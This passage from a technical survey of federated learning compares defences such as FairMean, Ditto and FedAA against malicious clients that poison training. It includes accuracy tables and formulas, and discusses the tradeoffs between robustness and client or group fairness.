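| Method | No attack | Random labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 71.5%, 54.6% | 60.6%, 37.6% | 60.0%, 33.0% |
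| q-fair learning | 67.9%, 57.2% | 60.6%, 46.3% | 62.7%, 38.4% |
| q-fair learning with trimmed mean | 67.9%, 57.2% | 32.7%, 0.5% | 34.3%, 8.7% |
| H-nobs | 67.9%, 57.2% | 63.4%, 50.8% | 56.4%, 41.2% |
| FairMean | 70.2%, 55.9% | 61.5%, 52.0% | 61.4%, 51.0% |

Adding the trimmed mean to q-fair learning was far worse than using no defence, and left one honest client with a model that was almost always wrong. FairMean did best for the worst-served client under both attacks, though another fairness method, AdaFed, came within half a point when labels were swapped. Without an attack, FairMean was 1.4 points less accurate than FedAvg.

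FairMean protects only against clients that follow the procedure but have false labels. Each client applies the weight itself, so a client that ignores the procedure can send an update of any size, and the server will include it in the average. FairMean would therefore offer little protection against most of the attacks used to test FUSE.

### A separate model for each client

FUSE and FairMean both try to make one model work for everyone. Ditto, from Li and colleagues, gives each client a complete model of its own, not just the separate final layer that Toso and colleagues use. The clients train a global model $w^*$ together as usual, and each client $k$ also keeps a personal model $v_k$ that minimises

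$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w^*\rVert^2$$

The first term fits the model to the client's own data, and the second penalises it for moving away from the global model. With $\lambda = 0$, the client learns alone, and with a very large $\lambda$, it uses the global model. The personal model never leaves the client, so Ditto sends the server nothing extra.

The penalty also determines how much of an attack reaches the client. If the model is a single number and the client's loss is $\frac12(v_k - c)^2$, the solution is

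$$v_k = \frac{c + \lambda w^*}{1 + \lambda}$$

An attack that shifts the global model by 10 therefore shifts the personal model by 5 if $\lambda = 1$, but by only 0.9 if $\lambda = 0.1$. With a small $\lambda$, the client also learns less from the others.

For a simple estimation problem, Li and colleagues derive the best value:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,V}, \qquad V = \tau^2 + \frac{K_a\,(\tau_a^2 - \tau^2)}{K(K-1)}$$

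Each of the $K$ clients has $n$ examples, and $K_a$ of the clients are malicious. The noise in the examples has variance $\sigma^2$, and $\tau^2$ and $\tau_a^2$ measure how widely the true values vary among honest and malicious clients, respectively. A client should rely less on the global model if it has more data of its own, clients differ more, or the attack is stronger. The same $\lambda^*$ gives the lowest average error and the most even results across clients, so accuracy and client-level fairness do not conflict in this problem.

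In their experiments, Ditto was on average about 6 points more accurate under attack than the strongest robust rule, and its accuracy varied about 10% less between clients than with tilted training. In one test on clothing images, half of the clients were malicious and sent greatly enlarged updates. Accuracy was 27.5% with a single global model and 87.3% with Ditto. But clients that trained alone reached 87.6%, so working together did not improve accuracy under this attack. The researchers also assumed that clients could tell whether an attack was strong, and had them choose a smaller $\lambda$ if it was.

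Later tests were less favourable. In *FedAA*, He, Chen and Zhang (2024) attacked Ditto by having malicious clients reverse and rescale their updates. On CIFAR-10, Ditto was still 85.4% accurate with 20% of clients malicious, but its models collapsed at 30%. The same happened on three other image datasets. On a set of handwritten characters, 10% of clients sending the same random value for every parameter cut Ditto's accuracy from 88.1% to 48.7%, while clients that trained alone reached 85.2%. They blame the global model's lack of robustness. This fits the formula above, because the penalty passes on a fixed fraction of the attack, and even a small fraction of a very large shift can ruin a personal model.

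Sun and colleagues found that Ditto can also lose its fairness while keeping most of its average accuracy. When malicious clients sent the honest average with its sign reversed on CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 82% to 75%, while accuracy for the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy fell from 69% to 25%.

A server can strengthen Ditto by also protecting the global model. Li and colleagues did this by limiting the length of updates, which raised accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% in one test.

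FedAA protects the global model by keeping only the clients whose models are closest to the others. A reinforcement-learning program then weights these clients to maximise accuracy on a trusted dataset with equal numbers of each class. In a CIFAR-10 test with 20% malicious clients, keeping 80% of clients gave 90.3% accuracy and a variance between clients of 0.013. Keeping only 10% lowered accuracy to 87.9% and tripled the variance, while keeping 90% let attackers in and lowered accuracy to 85.6%. The server therefore has to guess the number of attackers, as it does with FUSE. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the worst attack reduced FedAA's accuracy to 22%.

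Ditto does not ensure group fairness, even when it works as intended. Li and colleagues measure fairness by how much accuracy varies between clients and use no sensitive attribute. By that measure, the ten hospitals in the opening example are perfectly fair. Each personal model also minimises the average loss over its own client's records, so a group that makes up 2% of a hospital's patients has little effect on that average.

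Personal models could even make results worse for such a group. A hospital with few minority patients depends on the global model for what other hospitals have learned about them. If the hospital lowers $\lambda$ to resist an attack, it loses much of that knowledge.
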